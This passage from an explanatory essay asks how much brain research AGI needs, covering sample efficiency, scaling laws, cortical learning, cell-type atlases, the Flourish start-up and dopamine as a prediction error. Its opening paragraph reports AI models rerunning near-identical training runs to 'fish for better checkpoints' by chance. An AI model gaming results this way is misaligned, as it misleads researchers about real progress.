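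GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and correcting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

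This is evidence against expecting AI to fill any gap by itself yet, because a technique from one recent paper is probably a much smaller discovery than a new way of learning. But newer models did better. The result is also consistent with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas.

The newer models' training data probably included the human technique, but they still could not fully match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Similarly, a published account of how the cortex learns might leave engineers with most of their work still to do.

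### The sample-efficiency gap

The dispute over missing ingredients comes to a head over *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child has heard something like 100 million words by the age of 12, and a young adult perhaps 200 million. Qwen 3, a Chinese language model, trained on 36 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so that comes to 27 trillion words:

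27,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 135,000

At a child's rate of listening, it would take more than three million years to hear as much.

Some people think the gap is fundamental and take it as a sign that brains learn by different rules. Others think it is mostly an illusion that comes from comparing unlike things. The brain is larger than any language model, it receives much more than words, and a child starting a new task already knows a lot about the world.

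Size is the easiest of these to calculate. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in the largest language models, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to this relationship, often called the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. In an infinitely large model, the term A/N^α would vanish. The data term could then grow by the same amount, so the model could match the original model's loss with less data. If the original model split its computation optimally between size and data, the infinitely large one would need fewer tokens by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). The original estimates of α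 and β, 0.34 and 0.28, give a factor of about 8.5. Later corrections to about 0.35 and 0.37 give about 7.

So even infinite size would explain less than a factor of 10 out of 135,000. The saving is somewhat larger for the many models that developers keep small and train for longer because small models are cheaper to run. A more serious objection is that loss is the wrong measure of skill. Even small language models from several years ago predict the next token better than people, but people are far better than those models at most other things. The formula also comes from models that were much smaller than a brain and trained on much more text than a person hears, so nobody knows how well it describes a network with 100 trillion parameters that has read only 200 million words.

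Counting sensory input can eliminate the gap between how much data a child and a language model receive. The eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits of distinct information a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that adds up to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token carries four bits. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model.

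Byrnes objects that people born blind are about as clever as everyone else, although by his rough estimate vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory input. The same goes for people who are both deaf and blind. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and adds that most visual input is repetitive. Someone who looks at a screen in a quiet room for an hour receives billions of bits and learns very little from most of them.

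This is a good reply to the bit-counting argument, but less effective against the idea that a child needs some contact with the physical world to learn what words mean, because a deafblind child can still touch things, move around and interact with other people.

### What people already know

Experiments support the argument from prior knowledge. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game with platforms, ladders, spikes, a key and a door. New players already assume that ladders are for climbing, spikes hurt, keys open doors and things fall downwards. The researchers made versions that removed the clues these assumptions rely on but left the underlying game the same. In one they replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks. In others they added extra blocks as distractions, covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces would bear weight,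 made things that worked alike look different, or turned the game on its side.

People finished the original game in under two minutes. When the experimenters hid all the main clues about objects at once, people took more than 20 minutes, moved almost at random, and often resorted to memorising what had killed them. Removing most of these clues had little effect on a reinforcement learning program that played a smaller game of the same kind, because the program had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders. It slowed down only when similar objects no longer looked alike.

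Much of people's speed therefore came from what they knew beforehand. But even in the hardest version, they knew that objects persist, that actions have causes and that a game has a goal, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast the human learning algorithm would be with no knowledge.

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built some of the knowledge people have into a program called EMPA. It starts with the assumption that a game consists of objects that obey physical rules, agents that act on desires, and goals. It infers each game's rules from what it observes, then simulates possible moves before choosing one. On 90 games in the style of early Atari titles, it learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play.

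Together, the two experiments suggest that a fairly ordinary learning method can match human speed once it has the right assumptions. But EMPA is not a deep network, and its designers wrote its assumptions by hand, so it doesn't show how a general system would acquire such assumptions itself. Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on EMPA, is among the researchers who think evolution supplies some of them. If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes thinks, children have to learn nearly all of them, and how they do it so quickly still needs to be explained.

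Driving is the usual example outside the laboratory. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving companies have recorded hundreds of millions or even billions of miles. Byrnes accepts that this comparison is unfair, because the teenager has also had some 17 years of seeing, moving and talking. He proposes a fairer one, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in real cars. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because any company that had one would have used it and saved itself years of work.

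Hardware may be part of the answer. The computer in many of Tesla's cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses, and a smaller network needs more data to do the same job. A car maker could have a good general learner and still be unable to fit it in the car. Byrnes doubts that hardware is what limits the companies. His thought experiment can't settle the matter, since nobody has tried it with a network of the brain's size, but it removes the easiest objection to the driving example, which is that the teenager had a head start.

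### Better machine learning, or neuroscience?

Even if some of the gap is real, engineers might close it without studying brains, and they have already made progress on narrow tasks. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns a model of how a game works and uses it to simulate possible moves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the usual human benchmark on 15 of them. It failed badly on some of the others. In *Private Eye*, where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any points, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for the human.

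Byrnes thinks that results like this overstate how efficiently the machine learns, because they count only real play and leave out the much larger amount of practice in imagination. People also rehearse and remember, but they have to stop attending to the world while they do it, and all their practice, real and imagined, has to fit into one lifetime. Whether his objection matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer with little data and plenty of computing power will gladly use more computation to make up for the missing data. But someone judging whether AI has found the brain's method has to count the imagined practice.

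Language models can also be trained with less new text. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. Researchers reported in 2026 that a language model learned faster if it was first trained to predict patterns of changing coloured squares, each governed by a hidden rule. Starting with about 160 million tokens of these patterns helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, although the patterns contain no facts about the world. Companies have had little reason to pursue such methods while new text was cheap, which may explain some of the present gap in data efficiency.

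Gwern proposes a more radical change, based on a phenomenon called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems first memorises the answers and gets new problems wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to get new problems right, because it has replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Gwern suggests that people do something like this on a much larger scale. A brain is enormous for the amount it has to learn, remembers little word for word, and may be forced to find general rules instead.

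An AI version would have somewhere between 10 trillion and several hundred trillion parameters, and would train on only about 100 million words. Its learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the weights, would repeatedly rise very high and fall again, to move the network away from solutions that rely on memorization. Gwern expects such a model to do badly on most tests until late in training, and thinks this is why impatient researchers haven't found it. The proposal is speculative, but engineers could test it without learning anything new about the brain. If it worked, it would show that human sample efficiency comes mainly from size and a training schedule.

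Gwern also argues that if brains had a much better learning method, researchers should have seen more sign of it. The many rules they have proposed for how real neurons might learn have done no better than backpropagation on AI tasks, and usually worse. Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new mechanism. That similarity does make a special *human* method unlikely, but all primates might share a good one. The failed rules are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were guesses about what neurons do. If the brain's actual rule is better than any of them, experiments on brains are one of the likelier ways to find it.

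The start-up Flapping Airplanes, whose name suggests a compromise between imitating nature and ignoring it, wants to train AI on far less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that much more efficient learning is possible and as a source of ideas, but they don't intend to copy it. This approach resembles past successful uses of neuroscience in AI, and it requires much less than a full account of how the cortex learns.

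If a more efficient method exists, people disagree about how much computation it would need. Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI could train from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming processor. His critics expect training to need at least a thousand times as much computation. They point out that most known ways of learning from less data, such as planning, replay and synthetic training text, use more computation for every real example. Byrnes says his guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how quickly it learns.

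### Forecasts and the pace of brain research

Even if neuroscience could supply a useful method, it might not do so in time. Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic has automated its own research gives late 2027, and extending the trend in staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

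Brain research moves much more slowly than AI research. A US government programme to map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and record its neurons' activity began in 2016 and published its main results in 2025. A ten-year project that started now would finish in 2036, and its findings would then take time to reach engineers. Thirty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first reports on the visual cortex and the network that LeCun trained to read digits.

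If forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are right, only brain research that is already published or nearly finished can affect the first AGI. If they are wrong, one likely reason is that current methods lack something important, and neuroscience would have time to help find it. Brain research is therefore most likely to speed up AGI if AGI would otherwise take a long time. Someone who gives the short forecasts a 50% chance can still think neuroscience matters a good deal if they are wrong.

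AI could also speed up brain research. Mapping a brain means tracing the branches of each neuron through thousands of thin slices, and computers already do most of the tracing. In 2024, a group led by Viren Jain of Google and Jeff Lichtman of Harvard published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex that used machine learning in this way. People still have to correct the computer's mistakes, which took about 33 years of human labour for the map of a whole fruit fly brain published the same year. Better AI could greatly reduce that labour. It could also search existing recordings for patterns and suggest which experiments to do next.

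Some steps in neuroscience research will be harder to speed up. Animals take time to grow and to learn a task, microscopes image tissue at a limited speed, and testing a theory of learning usually requires an experiment on a living brain. Analyzing data ten times faster would do little to shorten a project if most of its time goes to raising and training mice.

Neuroscience done by AI would also come too late to support the strongest form of the claim that AGI requires learning more about the brain. An AI built with current methods that could work out how the cortex learns would already be doing much of what AGI is supposed to do. Its discoveries might still lead to a cheaper or more efficient AGI. They might also help with safety, provided that people waited for them before building anything more powerful.

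## How much of the brain would have to be understood to copy its intelligence?

Steve Byrnes argues in the podcast interview *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (Brain Inspired, 2022) that AGI would only require understanding the brain well enough to build something that thinks as well as it does. Some neuroscientists put AGI a century or more away because they think the brain is too complicated for anyone to understand sooner, but Byrnes says they are estimating how long it would take to understand the brain completely.

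### Inscrutable circuits with simple jobs

Byrnes (2020) begins *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* by conceding that the brain probably does some useful things in ways nobody will ever understand. He first illustrates this with a circuit that the engineer Adrian Thompson designed in 1996, using simulated evolution on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. The winning design did this with 37 logic gates and no clock, which looks impossible. It also behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and some of its parts seemed to influence one another through stray electromagnetic effects or the power supply instead of the wires.

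Neurons have even more of these side channels for evolution to use. A neuron's branches carry signals, but they are also tiny springs, and evolution may have used that property somewhere. Byrnes takes the same view of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He guesses that removing them would break many of the brain's computations, but that if glia had never existed, other circuits would have evolved to do the same things.

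Thompson's circuit does something simple, however. The slow tone rises 10 times in a hundredth of a second and the fast one 100 times, so a program can tell them apart by counting the rises and checking whether there are more than 50. Byrnes thinks that if any brain circuit does something useful, people can likewise find out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so those regularities should explain why the circuit is useful, even if nobody can follow how it works.

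Byrnes's main biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades. Yet according to Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain*, which Byrnes quotes without having checked its references, Eve Marder's laboratory still can't fully explain how even small parts of the ganglion work. One difficulty is that the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. But the ganglion's job is to produce a rhythm, and Byrnes points out that he could do that in one line of Python.

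Marder's own research supports him on this. In 2004 she, Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of the circuit, each with different settings. More than 400,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range seen in real lobsters, although their settings varied enormously. An engineer who copied one lobster's settings would therefore mostly be copying details that the rhythm doesn't require.

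The single line of Python leaves out the effect of temperature. When experimenters warm a crab's ganglion from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm speeds up about fourfold, yet each neuron keeps firing at the same point in the cycle. Someone who had watched the circuit at only one temperature wouldn't know this, but once they did, they could add it to the program in a minute.

The dispute over how animals detect motion is similar. Researchers have debated two models of the circuit for more than half a century, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. Both models compare the light at neighbouring points after a short delay. In the weevil model the comparison strengthens the response to movement in the preferred direction, while in the rabbit model it cancels the response to movement in the opposite direction. In 2017 researchers published a wiring map of the relevant neurons in the fruit fly, including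 which connections excite and which inhibit, but Cobb reports that even this did not settle the dispute. Both sides agree that the circuit detects the direction of movement, and a programmer who needs a motion detector can use either model.

### Why a worm might be harder than a person

Byrnes draws a conclusion that he admits sounds strange. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. (The much-studied worm *C. elegans* has 302.)

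To understand a worm's nervous system fully, a researcher would have to explain every way in which it helps the worm survive and reproduce. A feature of a neuron might be a side effect or an adaptation to an event that happens once in five generations, and an observer would struggle to tell which. Byrnes imagines an instinct that helps an animal in 500 kinds of situation and harms it in 499. Evolution would keep the instinct, but there would be no simple explanation for it. Someone who studies human intelligence, by contrast, starts with a list of abilities to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing a machine, and can ignore whatever does not contribute to them.

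The comparison is unequal because it sets a complete account of the worm against a partial account of the person. Explaining how a worm crawls towards food would also be far easier than explaining the whole worm. Byrnes later made much the same point in a note added to the essay. His argument still supports a weaker claim, that the number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a system is to understand, because the difficulty depends so much on what has to be explained.

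He is also more confident about the cortex than about the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks the cortex has one general job, so any trick it uses must somehow help with that job. The other two have many separate instincts and may contain plenty of calculations with no simple description, and he expects them to be harder to understand.

This argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what a circuit does to writing code that does it. A rhythm is easy to program because people already know how to make one. Byrnes describes the job of the cortex almost as briefly: it learns patterns in its inputs, builds a predictive model and uses the model to choose actions that bring more reward. But AI researchers have been trying for decades to write a program that does this as well as a human brain. In Marr's terms, Byrnes has stated what the cortex computes, and engineers still need the algorithm.

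Byrnes argues that an intelligible explanation has to exist, but it might take a long time to find. One of his own examples is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out, which he cited as an obvious pattern that mathematicians had not explained in 150 years of intense effort. In 2020, Byrnes guessed that the missing knowledge about the cortex would arrive within a few decades, but called this "a not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

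### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

How much engineers would need to know depends heavily on what the cortex contains at birth. If it starts with almost no knowledge of the world and learns by roughly the same algorithm everywhere, engineers would need that algorithm, a rough plan of how the regions connect, and settings such as how fast each region learns. If evolution has instead built many specialised abilities into the cortex, engineers would also have to copy those or find another way for the AI to acquire them.

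The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made the classic case for a common algorithm across the cortex in 1978. Most of the cortex has six layers, with similar kinds of cells and similar connections between them, whether the region deals with sight, touch or language. Mountcastle suggested that every region performs the same basic operation and that regions differ mainly in what they connect to.

Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this idea in newborn ferrets. They cut off the normal input to the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that part instead, so the auditory cortex began to receive visual signals. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

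The group then tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the animals to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal side. When a light later appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights. So a region that normally processes sound had come to process sight, but vision on the rewired side was less sharp than normal, and the map of the cells' preferred angles was less orderly.

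Experience also shapes the regions that look most specialised. Monkeys and people have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. In 2017 Margaret Livingstone's group at Harvard reported that three monkeys that had never seen a face, because their keepers wore masks, had no face patches. They did have patches for hands, which they saw constantly. But in 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues reported that when people born blind felt models of faces, their brains responded in about the same place as sighted people's do. Inborn wiring between regions may therefore determine where the brain learns about faces, even if the learning requires experience.

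Another argument rests on the size of the genome. It has about 3.1 billion pairs of chemical letters, and each pair carries two bits, so the total is about 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. To specify one connection, the genome would have to say which of some 86 billion neurons it leads to, which takes about 36 bits. For 150 trillion synapses that comes to

150 × 10¹² × 36 ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

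This is about 870,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

The calculation shows that genes cannot specify the brain's connections one at a time, but they could encode short rules that generate a great deal of wiring. Zador calls the genes' limited capacity the *genomic bottleneck* and draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. In a 2019 paper, he pointed out that colts walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. He argued that animals learn so fast because evolution has encoded useful wiring rules in their genes, and that much of what AI researchers attribute to clever learning is inborn.

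Zador and colleagues tested part of this idea on artificial networks in 2024. They gave every artificial neuron a short label and trained a much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, to compute the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. On some tasks the small network was hundreds of times smaller than the full list of connections, and the large network it generated performed almost as well before any training as an ordinary network did after training. A small genome could therefore encode a lot of skill, at least in principle.

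Byrnes and Zador agree that animals are born with skills, but they disagree about whether the cortex is born with many of its own. The inborn skills of colts and spiders are consistent with Byrnes's view, because he attributes such skills to the brainstem and other inborn circuits.

Mice are attracted to some smells and repelled by others from birth, and the posterolateral cortical amygdala mediates these reactions. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (2026), researchers used light to switch on neurons in this region. The mice avoided stimulation of the front part and sought out stimulation of the back part. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, so an inborn layout of good and bad there fits poorly with his view. He could treat this region as an exception and still hold that the areas responsible for language and planning learn from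 scratch, but each such exception would make his division of the brain less clear.

Cortical regions also differ more than Mountcastle's idea might suggest. The fourth layer, which is thick in the visual cortex, is barely present in the motor cortex. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* compares nine cortical regions from six human donors to identify the genetic controls that make the regions different. *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization* (Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues, 2026) links the specialisation of areas involved in primate vision to differences between the neurons themselves.

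Byrnes can explain such differences as different settings of one algorithm, much as engineers train image models and language models by the same method but lay out the networks differently. Anatomy alone can't show whether he is right, because a difference in layers might be a minor adjustment or a sign of a separate algorithm, and nobody can tell which without a good theory of what the layers do.

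### Counting cell types

*Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* (Siegel, 2023) reports that a network of researchers spent six years on 32 million cells and identified more than 5,300 types by the genes that each cell uses. Most of the variety was deep in the brain. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one well-known estimate from 2004 gave it as many as 1,000 types of its own. In The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain*, the atlas researcher Hongkui Zeng recalls that the team had assumed other parts would resemble the cortex and found them very different.

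*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews these maps and interprets them using Byrnes's two subsystems. Within each of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, different areas mostly share the same cell types, with modest local variations. The small clusters of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem mostly have cell types of their own.

Chen and Macosko express the contrast as two scaling laws. If a region has *N* neurons, the number of cell types *T* grows roughly as

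T ∝ Nᵏ

The number of types increases more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning subsystem, where *k* is less than 1, and faster in the steering subsystem, where *k* is greater than 1. As a made-up example, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if *k* were 0.5, and about 250 times as many if *k* were 1.2.

Chen and Macosko explain the pattern by what each subsystem has to do. A general learning algorithm gets better with more copies of the same parts, as a language model does with more parameters, which would help explain how the human cortex could grow so quickly in evolution. Inborn reactions each need their own circuits. To keep food out of the airway during swallowing, for example, the brainstem has to operate dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping track of breathing. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the part of a company's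 software that handles tax rules, where somebody has to write out every special case.

If Chen and Macosko are right, a researcher who understood one small piece of cortex would know a lot about the rest of it, but would have to study the steering subsystem one cell type at a time. This matches Byrnes's earlier prediction about which parts would be hard to understand. The support is not fully independent, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing. The cell counts are independent of him, because the atlas teams collected them for other purposes.

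Counts of cell types are weaker evidence about whether the cortex learns from scratch, because two pieces of cortex could contain identical kinds of cells and still have different inborn connections between them.

### A neuroscientist looks at a microprocessor

A system built from only a few kinds of parts does not necessarily perform one repeated operation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran early home computers. Its designers built it from just two kinds of transistor, yet it contains separate circuits for adding numbers, storing them and decoding instructions.

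Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' usual methods would work on a system that people already understand. Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly lack data, and that larger recordings and better analysis will reveal how the brain processes information. So Jonas and Kording simulated the chip, which gave them more data than any neuroscientist has had about a brain. They had a complete wiring map, and they could record every transistor at every moment and remove any of them. The behaviour they tried to explain was how the chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

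They first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Of 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when removed and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. A transistor that stopped only *Donkey Kong* carries out some tiny step, perhaps part of an addition, that the other games don't need, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

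Their other methods also produced results that looked like familiar findings about the brain. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as a neuron in the visual cortex might, although they don't directly produce that brightness. Average activity across patches of the chip rose and fell in rhythms that resembled brain waves. A statistical method for finding patterns across all the recordings did pick out the chip's clock. But none of these results came close to explaining the chip as an engineer would, by describing how it fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to the right circuit and stores the result. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods themselves may be inadequate, however much data neuroscientists collect.

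This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extract the brain's algorithm from recordings and wiring maps alone, but less of one for Byrnes. He puts his hopes in researchers who already know what useful learning algorithms look like, know the neuroscience and psychology, and look for a way to fit the three together. Similarly, a person who knows how computers add could search the 6502's wiring for an adder and find one.

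The 6502 is still an easier case than the cortex. Textbooks explain how chips add, but none explains how a network can learn as much as a child does from as little experience. If the cortex uses a principle that AI researchers have never thought of, they won't know what to look for, and they may already have data that shows it without recognizing it.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works towards whole brain emulation, argues that researchers cannot infer the brain's high-level functions from a few observed behaviours, because many different systems would produce the same behaviours. Suppose a machine prints the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. An observer might write a program that keeps doubling, so that the next number is 32. But the machine may be counting the largest number of pieces a disc can be cut into by joining one, two, three, four and then five points on its edge with straight lines.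 With six points the largest number is 31, so the observer's program computes the wrong function even though it matches every number printed so far.

A program written from observations of the crab's ganglion at one temperature would fail at another. Something as complicated as human thought presumably holds many more such surprises. Koene's remedy is to look inside the system and use its structure to rule out explanations that only happen to fit the observations.

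Someone who wants to build AGI can argue that they don't need to copy the brain's exact function, as someone emulating a particular person would. They only need a program that works about as well, and they can check whether it does by running it. If the program can learn a new trade, it hardly matters that a brain would have learned it differently. If it can't, the builder knows that something is missing and roughly where to look. This argument is persuasive for abilities that people can test, but much less so for how a system will behave in situations nobody thought to test, where it could differ from the brain without anyone noticing in time.

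### Flourish

The start-up Flourish is betting that the knowledge needed to copy the brain's intelligence is small enough to find. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Thomas Reardon was raising money for the company. Reardon started the Internet Explorer project at Microsoft, later took a doctorate in neuroscience, and sold Meta a company that reads nerve signals at the wrist. By early June Flourish had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

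Flourish's founders are looking for what they call the brain's "core algorithm", according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). They plan to map neurons and their connections with electron microscopes in their own laboratory. One focus will be cortical columns, narrow groups of cells that run through the layers of the cortex and that Mountcastle thought were its repeated unit. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether columns have a function. Some squirrel monkeys have columns that favour one eye or the other while others lack them, and nobody has found that this affects how well they see.

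The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* explains that Flourish intends to turn what it learns into new software, not new chips. The company wants its system to run on 20 to 50 watts. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain, which would be about 600 watts, so its target is a 12- to 30-fold reduction. SiliconANGLE adds that the company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, by about mid-2031. Before then, it hopes to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. It is also working on a memory system meant to reduce the data needed for training.

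In coverage from spring and early summer 2026, Flourish had no working model, benchmark result or product, and investors were paying for the idea and Reardon's track record.

Reaching the power target would not by itself show that Flourish had found a core algorithm, because a small model on an efficient chip can also run on very little power. AGI also does not need to use so little power. Byrnes estimated that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. That would be 200 kilowatts, which costs about $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

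Better evidence would be a model that learns from far less data than its rivals, or keeps learning for months without forgetting, because of a principle that came from the laboratory's measurements. Outsiders could test this by removing the principle and seeing whether the advantage disappeared, as ARC Prize did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. If Flourish has failed by 2031, the failure will be harder to interpret, because the cortex might have no single algorithm, or a wiring map might not reveal it. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring map of a microprocessor, and standard neuroscience methods still didn't explain how it processed information.

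## What do the basal ganglia and dopamine compute, and would knowing more speed up AI?

Neuroscientists have a better theory of the basal ganglia than of the cortex. In the 1990s they noticed that the cells that supply the striatum with dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much like one term in a reinforcement learning algorithm, and they have been testing the resemblance ever since. The basal ganglia are therefore a good case for studying what AI builders gain from learning what a brain circuit computes.

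### From cortex to action

Nearly every part of the cortex sends signals to the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex. The basal ganglia allow an action mainly by reducing this inhibition.

Two routes lead from the entrance to the exit:

- The **direct pathway** begins with striatal cells that have the D1 type of dopamine receptor. These cells inhibit the exit cells, which frees the thalamus and makes an action more likely.
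- The **indirect pathway** begins with striatal cells that have the D2 type. These cells inhibit an intermediate region that normally restrains the exit cells. The exit cells then fire more, and the action becomes less likely.

In 2013, Guohong Cui and colleagues found that the direct and indirect pathways both become more active when a mouse starts to move, so the common textbook comparison to an accelerator and a brake is too simple. Perhaps the direct pathway promotes one action while the indirect pathway suppresses competing actions.

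Dopamine comes from two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Dopamine fibres end on the same tiny spines of striatal cells as cortical fibres, so dopamine is well placed to change the strength of the cortical connections. In the standard account, a burst of dopamine strengthens whichever connections onto D1 cells have just been active, and a dip does the same for D2 cells. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in slices of mouse brain that a connection onto a D1 cell grew only if dopamine arrived within about two seconds of the connection's activity.

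Suppose a child reaches for an unfamiliar fruit and it tastes better than expected. The sight of the fruit will then more strongly excite the D1 cells for reaching, so the child will be more likely to reach for it again. If the fruit tastes worse than expected, the sight of it will more strongly excite the D2 cells instead.

### Actor and critic

Reward often comes long after the action that earned it. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat that reaches a dead end in a maze many steps after a wrong turn and has to work out which turn was the mistake.

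In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that handles this problem with two learners. The *critic* learns a value function, and the *actor* chooses actions. After each step, the critic calculates the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, V(next) is the critic's estimate for the new situation, V(now) is its estimate for the situation just left, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises its estimate for the situation just left, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action it took there.

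Suppose the rat is at a junction with a value of 0.4 and turns left into a corridor with a value of 0.6. There is no food in the corridor, so with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The rat can learn that turning left was a good choice before it reaches any food.

In the usual mapping onto the brain, dopamine carries δ, the lower (ventral) striatum is the critic and the upper (dorsal) striatum is the actor. John O'Doherty and colleagues found some support for this in 2004, when they scanned people who were learning which pictures led to fruit juice. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error whether the people or a computer chose the pictures, while activity in the dorsal striatum followed it only when the people chose.

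### Three drops of juice and a disappointment

An example shows what dopamine neurons should do if they carry δ. A thirsty monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice, which counts as a reward of 1. Nothing predicts the light, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0. Suppose γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the critic corrects its estimate by half of each error.

When the light comes on, there is no juice yet, so the error is V(light) − 0. When the juice arrives, nothing will follow it, so the error is 1 − V(light). On the fourth trial, the juice does not arrive.

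| Trial | δ at the light | δ when juice is due | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Over the first three trials, the error moves from the juice to the light. On the fourth, no juice comes, which produces a large negative error at the moment the juice was due.

The recordings that Schultz and colleagues analysed show the same pattern. In one task, monkeys had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate at the time the juice would have arrived. This was more than a second after the light, with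 no other signal in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons again fired a burst in response to it.

The theory also explains blocking, an old puzzle about learning. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food and leaves almost no error to correct. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used this effect to test whether dopamine causes learning. They activated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, which created an artificial error, and the rats then learned about the added signal.

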